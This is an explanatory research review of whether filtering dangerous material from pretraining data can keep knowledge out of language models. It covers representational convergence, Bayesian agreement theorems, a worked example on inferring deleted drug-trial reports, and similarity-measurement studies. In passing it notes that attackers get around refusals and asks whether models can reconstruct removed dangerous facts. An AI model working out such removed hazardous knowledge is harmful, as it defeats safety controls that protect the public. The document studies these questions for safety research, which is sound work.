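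Training on several kinds of data would make filtering harder. Huh and colleagues argue that if images and text lead to the same representation, pictures should help train a language model and sentences should help train a vision model. They even imagine a conversion rate between pixels and words as training data. If they are right, a developer who removes a subject from the text may also have to remove it from photographs, diagrams and videos, where a list of blocked words is no help.

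Strong learners can also extract something from very poor material. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) shuffled the words within documents and added these documents to a sample of web text. The scrambled documents made a model with 15 million parameters worse at predicting ordinary text. A model with 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, improved with them, except when the scrambled text outweighed the ordinary text by eight to one, and the team expected more training to close that gap. They explain that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris". A filter that leaves fragments of a subject behind may therefore leave more information than it seems to, although the team measured how well the models predicted text in general, not whether they had recovered any particular fact.

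A developer can respond by filtering more widely, but wider filters remove more of what users want. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, scored the documents in a pretraining corpus for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model safer but less useful, because general scientific knowledge can be dual-use. In a later post, Anthropic describes control over what a model knows as a more robust protection than refusals, which attackers can get around, but calls filtering a blunt instrument that produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A filter that keeps the model useful may therefore leave the evidence in place, because removing it could make the model less useful than developers will accept.

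The forum post *On excluding dangerous information from training* disputes this dilemma. It argues that dangerous information, such as the technical details of real cyberattacks, is fairly narrow and self-contained, so a developer can leave it out without making the model much worse at anything else. It also notes that models need many examples to learn something, so a filter that misses a few documents could still work. If the information is self-contained, the remaining data do not imply the removed facts. That is more plausible for the exact steps of one attack than for the principles of network security that make the attack possible.

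### The opposing case

The opposing case starts from the fact that a language model in pretraining learns from a corpus, not directly from the world. Its average error is lowest when the probability it gives each possible next token equals that token's frequency in the same context in the corpus. If a filter has changed those frequencies, a more capable model will match the changed frequencies more closely, and nothing in the training objective corrects for the change.

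Mohri and colleagues argue that language models cope well with changes in how often different subjects come up, but they expect trouble when the data change what text comes after a given context. A model that sees "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough should learn the wrong capital. A filter that removed half of all documents about France at random would change how often France comes up, but nearly all the remaining documents that name its capital would still give Paris. Removing only the documents that mention Paris would change what the corpus contains about the capital of France, even if every remaining sentence were true.

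Their main experiment also bears on whether more computation can replace missing text. They took random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard quality filters, the strictest of which left 2.1% of the sample. They then trained models of many sizes on the filtered and unfiltered versions for as long as further training helped. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted text better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. The result points to filters affecting even strong models, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise, because the removed pages contained something that longer training on the remaining pages did not replace. The evidence is indirect, because the filters targeted spam and repetition. It is also limited in scale, because the sample used to compare all five filters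 was the smallest, with only 670 million tokens. For the whole of Common Crawl, they estimate that training on the unfiltered text would overtake training on the output of one widely used filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also provides direct evidence against the idea that filters fail as models grow. It found that removing individual tokens became more effective with scale, which is the opposite of what O'Brien expects. But a trend among the models trained for that paper may not continue to much more capable ones.

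### One example for both sides

Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and 20 report nausea. A developer's filter deletes 15 of the 20 reports and keeps the other 80 patients' records. The corpus then has 85 records, of which 5 mention nausea. A learner that treats the records as complete will estimate the rate of nausea at 5/85, or about 5.9%.

More data of the same kind will not help. With 85 records, chance alone would typically put the estimate about 2.6 percentage points away from 5.9%. With 85 million records, that typical error falls below 0.003 points, so the learner becomes almost certain of a figure that is less than a third of the true one.

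The relation between the true rate and the rate in the corpus is simple. Let *r* be the true rate and *d* the share of nausea reports that the filter deletes. The rate in the corpus is then

*q* = *r*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *rd*)

The numerator is the share of patients whose nausea reports remain, and the denominator is the share of all patients whose records remain. With *r* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.75, *q* is 0.05/0.85. A learner that knows *d* can recover the original rate. Since three out of four nausea reports are missing, it can count each remaining one as four, which turns the 5 reports into 20 and gives a rate of 20 out of 100.

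A second source that the filter did not touch can also supply the missing information. Pharmacy records might show that 20 of the 100 patients later bought tablets for nausea, or a newspaper might report the result of the original trial. Defenders of the middle form have this situation in mind. A large corpus contains more than one description of most things, and a filter written for one kind of document will often miss another.

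If the filter deletes all 20 reports, *d* is 1 and *q* is 0 whatever the true rate was. Even a learner given the filter's rule couldn't distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 60%, because it would see no reports of nausea in either case. To recover the rate, it would need more information, such as a note that 100 patients joined the trial, from which it could calculate that 20 records are missing.

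| Nausea reports left | Other records left | What else the learner knows | Conclusion from unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | nothing | 20% |
| 5 | 80 | nothing, and it trusts the records | 5.9% |
| 5 | 80 | the filter deleted three quarters of the reports | 20% |
| 5 | 80 | an unfiltered second source | 20% |
| 0 | 80 | the filter deleted every report | any rate above zero is possible |

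The example also separates two questions that a capable model could answer differently. The first is what the next record in this corpus will probably contain, and the right answer is "no nausea", with a probability of 94.1%. The second is how many patients felt sick. Pretraining directly rewards good answers to the first question. Experiments are needed to show whether a model that has learnt about filters, drug trials and missing data will use that knowledge to correct its answer to the second.

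### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 may seem to support the futility argument, because it gives conditions under which Bayesian learners with different opinions must come to agree. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible course of events, and revises it by the rules of probability after each observation.

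QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates the theorem with two people who watch the same coin. Before the first toss, one puts the probability of heads at 1/9 and the other at 8/9. After *n* tosses with *k* heads, their estimates are (1 + *k*)/(9 + *n*) and (8 + *k*)/(9 + *n*), which always differ by 7/(9 + *n*). That difference starts at about 0.78, falls to about 0.01 after 600 tosses, and approaches zero as the tosses continue.

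The theorem extends this to almost any kind of observation, and from the next observation to the whole future. Let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities that two learners assign to events, and let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the observations so far. Their disagreement is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event *A*:

*d*ₙ = max over *A* of | *P*(*A* given *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − *Q*(*A* given *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) |

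(Strictly, this is the smallest number that no such difference exceeds.) Blackwell and Dubins proved that *d*ₙ shrinks to zero, with probability 1 according to *Q*, as long as *P* gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under *Q*. Mathematicians call this condition absolute continuity. If it holds in both directions, both learners can be certain that they will eventually agree. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) explain in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* that the learners must agree on which events are possible. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads exactly half the time, and another is certain that it does so 60% of the time, no number of tosses will make them agree.

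The idea behind the proof is to track the ratio of the probabilities that the two learners gave to everything observed so far. Each new observation multiplies this ratio by *Q*'s probability for that observation divided by *P*'s. Under the theorem's condition, the ratio settles at a positive number. The multiplier must therefore approach 1, so the two learners come to give nearly the same probability to each new observation.

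Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the theorem: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data." The word "common" matters for filtering, because the formula for *d*ₙ assumes that both learners condition on the same observations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. If one learner instead receives the full patient records and the other receives the filtered ones, the formula no longer applies. Their estimates approach 20% and 5.9%, and the 14-point gap remains even if they started with identical priors. The theorem shows only that different starting points need not matter in the long run when learners share the same data.

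Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem concerns people who share a prior but have different private information, as QuantEcon explains. It guarantees agreement only if each person knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Two models trained separately do not exchange opinions in this way, so the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree.

Another reading of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem favours the opposing case. Suppose that *Q* is the process that produces the observations, rather than a second learner's opinion. Then, as *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) explains, the learner's predictions eventually become accurate. For a model trained on filtered text, that process includes the filter, so the theorem gives reason to expect accurate predictions about filtered records. It does not cover the patients whose reports the filter deleted. Neural networks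 are not exact Bayesian learners, so the theorem is at best a guide to what a very good learner would do.

Two learners can receive the same records, predict them equally well, and still disagree about the world that produced them. Suppose both consider only two explanations of the patient records. Either the records are complete and the rate is 5.9%, or the filter has deleted three quarters of the reports and the rate is 20%. Both explanations predict exactly the same stream of records, so no record can make a learner more confident in one over the other. A learner that starts out 90% sure that the records are complete will stay 90% sure, and its average estimate of the rate will remain about 7.3%. A learner that starts out only 10% sure will stay at about 18.6%.

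Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz found in 2015 that a much smaller doubt can have a similar effect. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes their example, in which two people use a long series of signals to decide which of two states the world is in. If each is certain how often each signal occurs in each state, both eventually identify the state and agree. If they are even slightly uncertain about those frequencies, they can interpret the same signals differently, and their final opinions can differ whatever signals they see. A model that knows only roughly how a filter worked may be in a similar position, and two such models could settle on different corrections.

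### From facts to actions

The opposing case includes another argument, which would hold even if filtering could hide nothing, that models that have learnt the same facts can still behave differently. Two models may both recover the true 20% rate of nausea, yet one tells a patient about it at once and the other mentions it only if asked. A corpus contains both frank and evasive doctors, and a model that has learnt to predict both still has to answer in some particular way.

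When filtering aims at behaviour, the futility argument must also assume that models which share a picture of the world come to act alike. Someone who believes in objective moral truths could reply that a capable learner will discover those too, along with the facts about drugs. But a model could correctly predict which answer honest people would approve of and still give the other one.

### The questions that decide between the two sides

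- How much do separately trained models still agree once researchers correct for chance and for the way they measure agreement?
- Does the agreement come from the world, or from the fact that developers train their models on much the same data?
- Are the things that models agree on true, or do models also share errors?
- Can a model work out a removed fact from the text that remains, and for which kinds of facts?
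- How much dangerous knowledge have filters kept out of real models, and does that protection weaken as models become more capable?
- Does a model trained on censored or slanted text correct for what is missing, or does it reproduce the slant?
- When two models know the same facts, can differences in their training data still make them act differently?

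## How much agreement remains when it is measured carefully

Two models that have nothing in common can still get a high similarity score. The score depends on the measure, how many numbers each model uses to represent an input, and how many layers researchers compare. Larger models tend to use more numbers and have more layers, so similarity can seem to rise with size even if the models have not become more alike. Gröger and colleagues worked out how these effects arise, then corrected for them in a repeat of Huh and colleagues' comparison of images and text.

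### Why unrelated models can look similar

The width of a representation, meaning the length of its list of numbers, strongly affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that compares two models' complete tables of similarities. To calculate the simplest version of CKA, researchers pair each position in model A's list with each position in model B's and compute the covariance of each pair across the items. The covariance is positive if the two numbers tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if they are unrelated. They then square all the covariances and add them up.

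If the models are unrelated, the true covariances are all zero. In a limited sample, however, each one comes out a little above or below zero by chance, and squaring makes all these errors positive. If the numbers have a variance of 1 and are independent of each other, each square averages 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items. Lists of *d*₁ and *d*₂ numbers have *d*₁ × *d*₂ covariances between them, so the expected sum, known as the cross-covariance energy, is

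*d*₁*d*₂ / (*n* − 1)

Finally, the researchers divide this sum by a measure of the variation within each model. This keeps the score between 0 and 1 but does not remove the effect of width. If both models represent every input by *d* independent random numbers, their CKA score on *n* items is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items, the score is about 0.11 for lists of 128 numbers, 0.5 for lists of 1,024 and 0.8 for lists of 4,096.

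The scores rise because random points in a space with many dimensions are all about equally far apart. Each model's table then has high values where an item is compared with itself and relatively low values everywhere else, so any two such tables look alike. Width also inflates the scores of related models. Gröger and colleagues prove for a simple case that widening the lists while keeping the number of items fixed pushes CKA towards 1, whatever the true similarity.

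The mutual nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem. Its chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1), depends on the number of neighbours (*k*) and the number of items (*n*), which researchers can hold fixed when comparing models of different widths.

Both measures are affected by the models' depth. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so Huh and colleagues kept only the highest score among the pairs of layers. Two models with 2 layers each have 4 such pairs, while two with 128 layers each have 16,384. If all the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest of 4 would average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 16,384 about four. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score.

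### Correcting by shuffling the pairs

One could try to calculate the chance level for each measure and each way of preparing the data. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate it from the models themselves:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, *s*.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a bridge may now have a caption about a wolf. This leaves each model's representations as they were and changes only which picture goes with which caption.
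3. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers again, using the same shuffle for all layers, and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, for example 200 times. The resulting scores show what width, depth and luck produce when the pairs are meaningless.
5. Put the 200 shuffled scores and the real one in order, and take the 191st of the 201 as a threshold, *τ*. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
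6. If *s* is no higher than *τ*, set the corrected score to 0. Otherwise, calculate (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), which leaves a perfect score at 1.

The search for the best pair of layers has to be repeated in every shuffle, because deep models still scored too high when the team corrected each pair separately and then took the highest result.

In the following invented example, an apparent rise with size disappears:

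| Models | Raw score *s* | Threshold *τ* | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pair | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 ÷ 0.90 = 0.20 |
| Large pair | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 ÷ 0.70 = 0.20 |

The team tested the method on random numbers of various widths. Raw CKA scores rose with width, while the corrected scores stayed at zero. When the team added a shared signal, the method detected it more often as the signal grew stronger, so the correction does not simply erase real similarity.

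### Neighbours without distances

Gröger and colleagues then applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Like Huh and colleagues, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each similarity measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language model's skill. A correlation of 1 would mean that similarity rises with skill in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

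| Measure | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, simplest version | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, version already adjusted for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit left after rotating one cloud onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour score, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour score, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The upward trend in the global measures, which take in all the points together, largely disappeared. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, but the team found no systematic rise. The trend in the neighbour scores hardly changed. The team found the same split when it compared language models with models trained on video, although small video models scored low whatever language model they were paired with.

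All 204 pairs of models were still more similar than chance would explain, on both global and local measures. But the evidence that global similarity grows with skill mostly disappeared. The correction doesn't affect Huh and colleagues' main evidence, which is based on the neighbour score rather than CKA.

The team next tested whether the models agree on how close neighbours are, as well as on which items are neighbours. They used a version of CKA that gives weight only to pairs of items that lie very close together. Raw scores were near 1, but after correction they fell to about zero, and most model pairs did no better than chance. The test may have had little to detect, because at such a narrow setting almost no two items count as close, so any two wide representations score as nearly identical. With wider settings, some agreement returned, but it did not keep rising as models became more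 skilled.

These results led the team to propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data "are converging to shared local neighborhood relationships". They named it after Plato's student Aristotle, whose *Categories* discusses relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two models can agree on which items are neighbours without sharing the overall arrangement. The team says it is still an open question why only the neighbours should converge.

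### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Whether ten neighbours are "local" depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a red sports car make up about 1% of the collection, and may include a lorry and a motorcycle because nothing closer is available. Among millions of pictures, all ten might be red sports cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tests how agreement changes as the collection grows. Alexei Efros, who had objected that Wikipedia's captions match its pictures unusually well, is a co-author.

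They kept the same 1,024 pictures as starting points but searched for their neighbours in larger collections, of up to a million items from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a collection of web images with captions. For a DINOv2 vision model and the language model OpenLLaMA, the results were:

| Items searched | *k* | Score | Chance level | Score ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | about 14 |
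| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | about 59 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.00000067 | about 12,000 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000067 | about 15,000 |

The two models picked the same nearest neighbour for about 58 pictures in every thousand when the collection held 1,024 items, but for about one in every thousand when it held 15 million. Even the lower figure may overstate their agreement, because most of the matches in the largest collections were near-copies the team had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

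The switch from Wikipedia to LAION could explain part of this drop, but with *k* = 1 the score had already fallen about fiftyfold by the time the Wikipedia collection reached a million. The team also reselected the best layers at each size, tried other vision and language models, and replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words. The longer descriptions raised the scores, but they still fell as the collection grew.

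A strict test might make any two models look different, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models that receive the same kind of input. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA picked the same nearest neighbour 59% to 62% of the time, however large the collection. Two sizes of DINOv2 did so 35% to 45% of the time. DINOv2 and CLIP, which belong to different families, agreed less often. As the collection grew, the image-text score fell about fiftyfold, while none of these same-input scores fell by more than half.

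The team concludes that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. In one example, a vision model matches a photo of a car with another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches the photo's caption with one about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they count as a disagreement in the score. The team compares this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, so that a tick's world consists of warmth and a bat's of echoes.

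This is also their reply to Gröger and colleagues. With about a thousand items and *k* = 10, they argue, the neighbour score measures agreement on broad categories, so the "local" similarity that remains after the correction is coarse. They add that the short Wikipedia captions limited how much similarity anyone could find. When they kept *k* at 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable up to 15 million items, where *k* was 150,000.

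### The levelling-off with stronger models

The size of the collection also affects the finding that better language models are more similar to vision models. Among a million items, Koepke and colleagues no longer saw this trend when they compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours, but they saw it again when they compared the nearest 1%. Better language models thus seem to agree more with vision models on broad categories, without agreeing correspondingly more on finer detail.

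The team also tested whether the trend continues in newer models, returning to the original 1,024 items. They fitted a straight line to the similarity and test results of 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had used, then checked whether the line predicted the similarity of 36 newer ones. With tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, similarity had levelled off, and the line predicted it less accurately than the newer models' average would have. With two tests closer to next-word prediction, the line still had some predictive value, but not when the team measured similarity with corrected global measures.

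The levelling-off may be partly due to the vision models, which were all DINOv2 networks, in four sizes. If a vision model captures only part of what a picture shows, improving the language model can increase the similarity between them only up to a point. The newer language models were also limited to those with publicly downloadable parameters, so the comparison left out the strongest commercial systems.

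### What a defender can answer

The scores remain far above chance, and they exceed it by a larger factor in the larger collection. In the table above, the score for *k* = 10 and 15 million items is about 12,000 times chance. (Koepke and colleagues state about 800, which fits the chance level for one million items.) Two unrelated models would be very unlikely to pick the same neighbour out of 15 million even once in a thousand attempts. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance shows only partial agreement. This is a fair reply to the claim that models already share one representation, but it has less force against the original hypothesis, which is only that they are moving towards one.

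The stable score for the nearest 1% also supports the case for convergence, because it shows that the broad agreement is not just a result of using a thousand pictures.

The neighbour score can also fall for reasons unrelated to how two models represent the world. Koepke and colleagues show this with a dataset in which one caption can have up to 12 pictures and one picture up to 11 captions. As they added pictures per caption, the neighbour score with *k* = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, because a picture's nearest neighbours were now other pictures of the same caption. Two global measures of the same representations barely changed. Koepke and colleagues accept that the drop reflects a limitation of the score rather than disagreement between the models.

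Finally, captions leave out some of what images show, which the weaker version of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis already allows for. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, using machine-written descriptions of increasing length. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. Agreement between images and text rose with longer descriptions but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, where it was only 51% to 58% of the agreement among vision models.

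Missing information therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Language models given the same descriptions ranked the pictures within a class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so the descriptions contained details that language models use consistently. Vision models ordered the same pictures differently.

Another analysis suggests that the disagreement lies in finer distinctions. When the team kept only the three directions in which each model's representations varied most, the RSA score between images and text was 0.75. Those directions presumably capture broad differences, such as animals versus vehicles. Adding the remaining directions lowered the score to 0.55, even though models of the same kind still agreed with each other.

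However, one set of figures fits their conclusion less neatly. Within single ImageNet classes, where only fine differences remain, agreement between images and text was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models. For the averages of whole classes, it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. Measured this way, the shortfall is about as large for broad categories as for the details within them.

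### Links, distances and scale

The local and global measures that Gröger and colleagues compare also differ in how they treat distance. The local neighbour score depends only on which items belong together, while the global measures, CKA and Procrustes, also depend on the distances between items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for a global measure that ignores distances.

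They joined all 1,024 items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, a single network of 1,023 links with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After the shuffling correction, all 204 pairs of vision and language models scored above chance, and the score generally rose with model size. Pairs that scored high on neighbours also tended to score high on links, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

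The team then gave a shared link or neighbour less weight the more the models disagreed about its length. Let *a* and *b* be the two lengths, each scaled to the typical distances in its own model. The weight is exp(−|log *a* − log *b*| / *τ*), where a smaller *τ* here makes the comparison stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is about 0.91 for *τ* = 1, 0.39 for *τ* = 0.1 and almost zero for *τ* = 0.01. At these three settings, the average neighbour score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score to 83%, 35% and 5.5%.

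A stricter rule necessarily lowers scores, so the drop alone proves little. The rise in scores with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees, which is more telling. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are linked, both locally and globally, but much less on distances. They confirm Gröger et al.'s finding about distances with a better-controlled test, but dispute that convergence stops at the neighbourhood.

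The tree still depends heavily on local structure, though. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. A high correlation with the neighbour score is therefore partly due to this overlap. The main test also used the same 1,024 pictures, so it doesn't answer the objection that neighbours in such a small collection reflect only broad categories.

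In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) measured how similarly 16 language models represent sentences from the web. They adapted RSA to count either all pairs of sentences or only nearby ones. The average correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs, 0.31 when each sentence's neighbourhood covered 20% of the collection, and 0.10 when it covered 0.5%. By this measure, language models are much more alike globally than locally.

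Correlations are often lower over a narrow range, because small errors matter more there, and this may explain part of the difference. But the method doesn't always produce lower local scores. In an artificial example with identical neighbourhoods but rearranged groups, Wu and Khosla obtained a perfect local score and a global score of only 0.14. They also found that local agreement isn't lower for every fine distinction. Within groups of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, the correlation was 0.50, about as high as the 0.48 across unrelated sentences. Within groups that shared only their grammatical form, it was 0.33.

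### Whether the findings conflict

Wu and Khosla's findings are compatible with those of Gröger and colleagues, who found that local agreement survives careful measurement and the global trend mostly does not. Gröger and colleagues asked whether similarity rises as models improve, while Wu and Khosla asked whether a given pair of models agrees more at large or at small scale. As Wu and Khosla point out, high global agreement doesn't have to be growing, so models can agree more at large scale even if only their small-scale agreement rises as they improve.

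Wu and Khosla's result also fits Koepke and colleagues' claim that broad agreement can hide different details, and extends it to models that all learn from text. It fits less well with the high local agreement that Koepke and colleagues found between language models, probably because the two studies chose different models and layers. The language models in Koepke and colleagues' neighbour test were two sizes of one family, and the team searched for the best-matching layers. Wu and Khosla included older and differently trained models and used the second-to-last layer of each. Sharing a type of input therefore doesn't guarantee that two text models agree in fine detail.

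The sharpest remaining conflict is about what "local" means. Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues show that, among a thousand items, more capable models agree more on which items are neighbours. Koepke and colleagues show that this increase disappears among a million items if one still counts only the ten nearest neighbours. Both findings can be correct, and together they support convergence on broad groupings but leave it doubtful whether models also converge on the finer order within them.

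### A test that could settle it

A decisive experiment would use at least a million items with detailed descriptions and measure agreement from the single nearest neighbour up to the nearest 1%. It would improve the vision and language models together, which Koepke and colleagues leave to future work, and apply the shuffling correction to the full search for layers. It would also compare each image-text score with the scores between equally capable models that share a type of input. If the gap between these scores at the single nearest neighbour shrank steadily as both kinds of model improved, that would strongly support the Platonic hypothesis. If the gap stopped shrinking while the models kept improving, the narrower claim of shared categories would describe the results better.

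The difference between broad and detailed agreement matters for filtering because a filter against dangerous biology usually targets details, such as particular mutations in bird flu. In a collection of a million documents, the 1% nearest to a paper on those mutations is 10,000 documents, perhaps most of the collection's virology. Two models can agree on many of these documents because both group virology together. That gives little reason to expect a model trained on filtered data to work out the mutations themselves.

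Researchers could test this more directly by taking models that differ only in what a filter removed, such as O'Brien and colleagues' models, and comparing how they represent many closely related passages about the missing subject. If the filtered model grouped those passages by mutation, as the unfiltered one does, it would have captured more of the subject's fine structure than the present evidence suggests. Low similarity would be harder to interpret, because the filtered model could still infer one dangerous fact from the remaining text while organizing the rest of the subject differently.

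## Whether the world or shared training data makes models alike

Two models can agree on broad categories because both reflect the same world, or only because both learnt from the same documents. Large language models have many documents in common. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, point out that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all learnt from parts of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also learnt from Wikipedia and collections of books. Most of these models also have similar designs, and all learnt by predicting the next token.

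The possibility that shared training data makes models alike weakens the argument that filtering is futile, because convergence supports that argument only if models form the same picture of the world from very different data. Comparisons between filtered and unfiltered models have the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed less than a tenth of the documents, so their filtered and unfiltered models would probably represent most subjects alike whichever explanation is right.

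### Varying the shared data

Li and colleagues trained pairs of networks and controlled how much training data the two shared. In the first design, both networks received the same pictures for a share α of every class, such as frogs or lorries, and different pictures for the rest. α ranged from 0 (no pictures in common) to 1 (identical training sets). They kept the size of the training set, the task and the network design the same. For text, they cut a corpus into 80 equal blocks and divided these between the two models.

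They applied this to image classifiers, to small language models trained on Shakespeare or on simple stories, and to variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. For each training collection, they trained ten pairs of image networks or six pairs of language models. They measured similarity mainly with centred kernel alignment (CKA), on data like the training data and on unfamiliar data. For example, they also gave handwritten digits to classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles.

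Similarity rose steadily with the share of common data, on both familiar and unfamiliar material. There were a few exceptions among the autoencoders, which the team suspects were too small to learn rich representations. Network width can inflate CKA, but it is unlikely to explain the trend because both networks in each pair had the same design.

However, even the networks with no pictures in common learnt from the same collection. Two halves of Wikipedia would likewise have the same editors, house style and ideas about what deserves an article, though they have no articles in common. The experiment therefore measures how much sharing items adds to the similarity between models, but not how similar two models would be if their data came from unrelated sources.

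### Varying the task

In the second design, Li and colleagues varied how many classes the two networks had in common. Similarity mostly rose with the number of shared classes, but networks that share classes also share pictures, so this design cannot separate their effects. With two of the image collections, similarity on familiar pictures was higher when the networks shared fewer classes. The team attributes this to the representations spreading more widely when more classes are shared. That explanation is doubtful, because CKA does not change when representations expand by the same factor in every direction.

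They therefore built a collection in which every picture combines a geometric shape, a digit and a colour. Both networks received exactly the same pictures, and only the labels differed:

| Task overlap | Labels for one network | Labels for the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | shape (8 classes) | digit (10 classes) |
| Half (one of three versions) | shape and digit (80 classes) | shape and colour (80 classes) |
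| Full | shape, digit and colour (800 classes) | shape, digit and colour (800 classes) |

Networks trained on the same pictures represented them more similarly when their tasks overlapped more. Accuracy does not explain the difference, because the classifiers at every level of overlap were right about 98.5% of the time or more. Shared training data and near-perfect accuracy are therefore not enough to make two networks represent pictures as similarly as two networks with the same task do.

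This result fits Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis that narrow tasks leave networks more room to differ. It also fits the rival explanation, since developers give nearly all language models the same task. The experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations. As the overlap grew, the number of features each network had to track also rose from one to three, so similarity may have increased partly because each network represented more of the picture.

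To compare the effects, the team calculated the mutual information between overlap and similarity, which measures how much one reveals about the other and is zero if they are unrelated. It was 0.360 when only data overlap varied, 0.566 when only task overlap varied, and 0.747 when both varied together. These figures measure how closely similarity follows overlap, not how much it rises. They also come from different experiments, and the 0.566 is based on one type of classifier and one image dataset. It is therefore safer to conclude that each kind of overlap raises similarity than that task overlap matters more than data overlap.

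### From small networks to large ones

Li and colleagues say they had too little computing power to draw conclusions about today's commercial models. Their image classifiers had roughly 11 million parameters, and their language models could read only 256 tokens at a time. They also compared only networks of the same design, while the convergence debate is largely about networks of different designs.

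The effect of sharing documents could well shrink as training sets grow. If a small collection of pictures happens to contain only green frogs, two networks trained on it may both learn to treat green as a sign of a frog. Larger collections have fewer such accidents, so networks trained on two large samples from the same source should learn nearly the same things about frogs, even if the samples share no pictures. But some subjects remain rare in even the largest corpus. If a fact appears in only five documents on the web, it still matters a great deal whether two models were trained on the same five.

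Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, provide some evidence on rare subjects ("alignment" in their title means similarity of representations). They gave language models and text embedding models the most frequent English words and computed the nearest-neighbour score for 500 words at a time, from common to less common. The models agreed more about common words, and the score fell roughly in a straight line as 1/√*f* increased, where *f* is a word's frequency. The typical error in a statistical estimate follows the same pattern, halving when the number of observations quadruples. The trend persisted among words that every model treats as a single token, and among nouns, verbs and adjectives tested separately.

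They interpret this as noise. Each model has seen few examples of a rare word, so it represents the word somewhat inaccurately, and the inaccuracies differ between models. If so, more data should bring models closer together. The team found support for this in 435 pairs of models. Pairs tended to be more similar when both models had seen a lot of training data and when both were recent. But larger and newer web corpora probably also overlap more, so shared documents could produce the same pattern. The largest model in these comparisons had 4 billion parameters, while the team estimates that the leading language models have more than a trillion.

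### What the test items contribute

Similarity also depends on the input. If models were similar only because they had learnt about the same world, they should have little in common when the input is meaningless. Wu and Khosla tested this by replacing the content words of 750 sentences with invented words of similar length and spelling. The average correlation between language models was 0.34 on these sentences and still 0.31 on shuffled lists of invented words. It was 0.38 on lists of real words without sentence structure. The correlation was highest on ordinary sentences, and it stayed at about 0.48 when only one word in each was invented.

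Lists of invented words don't describe anything, so the 0.31 must come from something other than shared knowledge of events, such as a shared sensitivity to spelling and length. Part of the measured similarity between models therefore evidently comes from sources other than the world. Subtracting 0.31 from the score for real sentences wouldn't show how much the world contributes, because models may rely less on spelling when the text has meaning.

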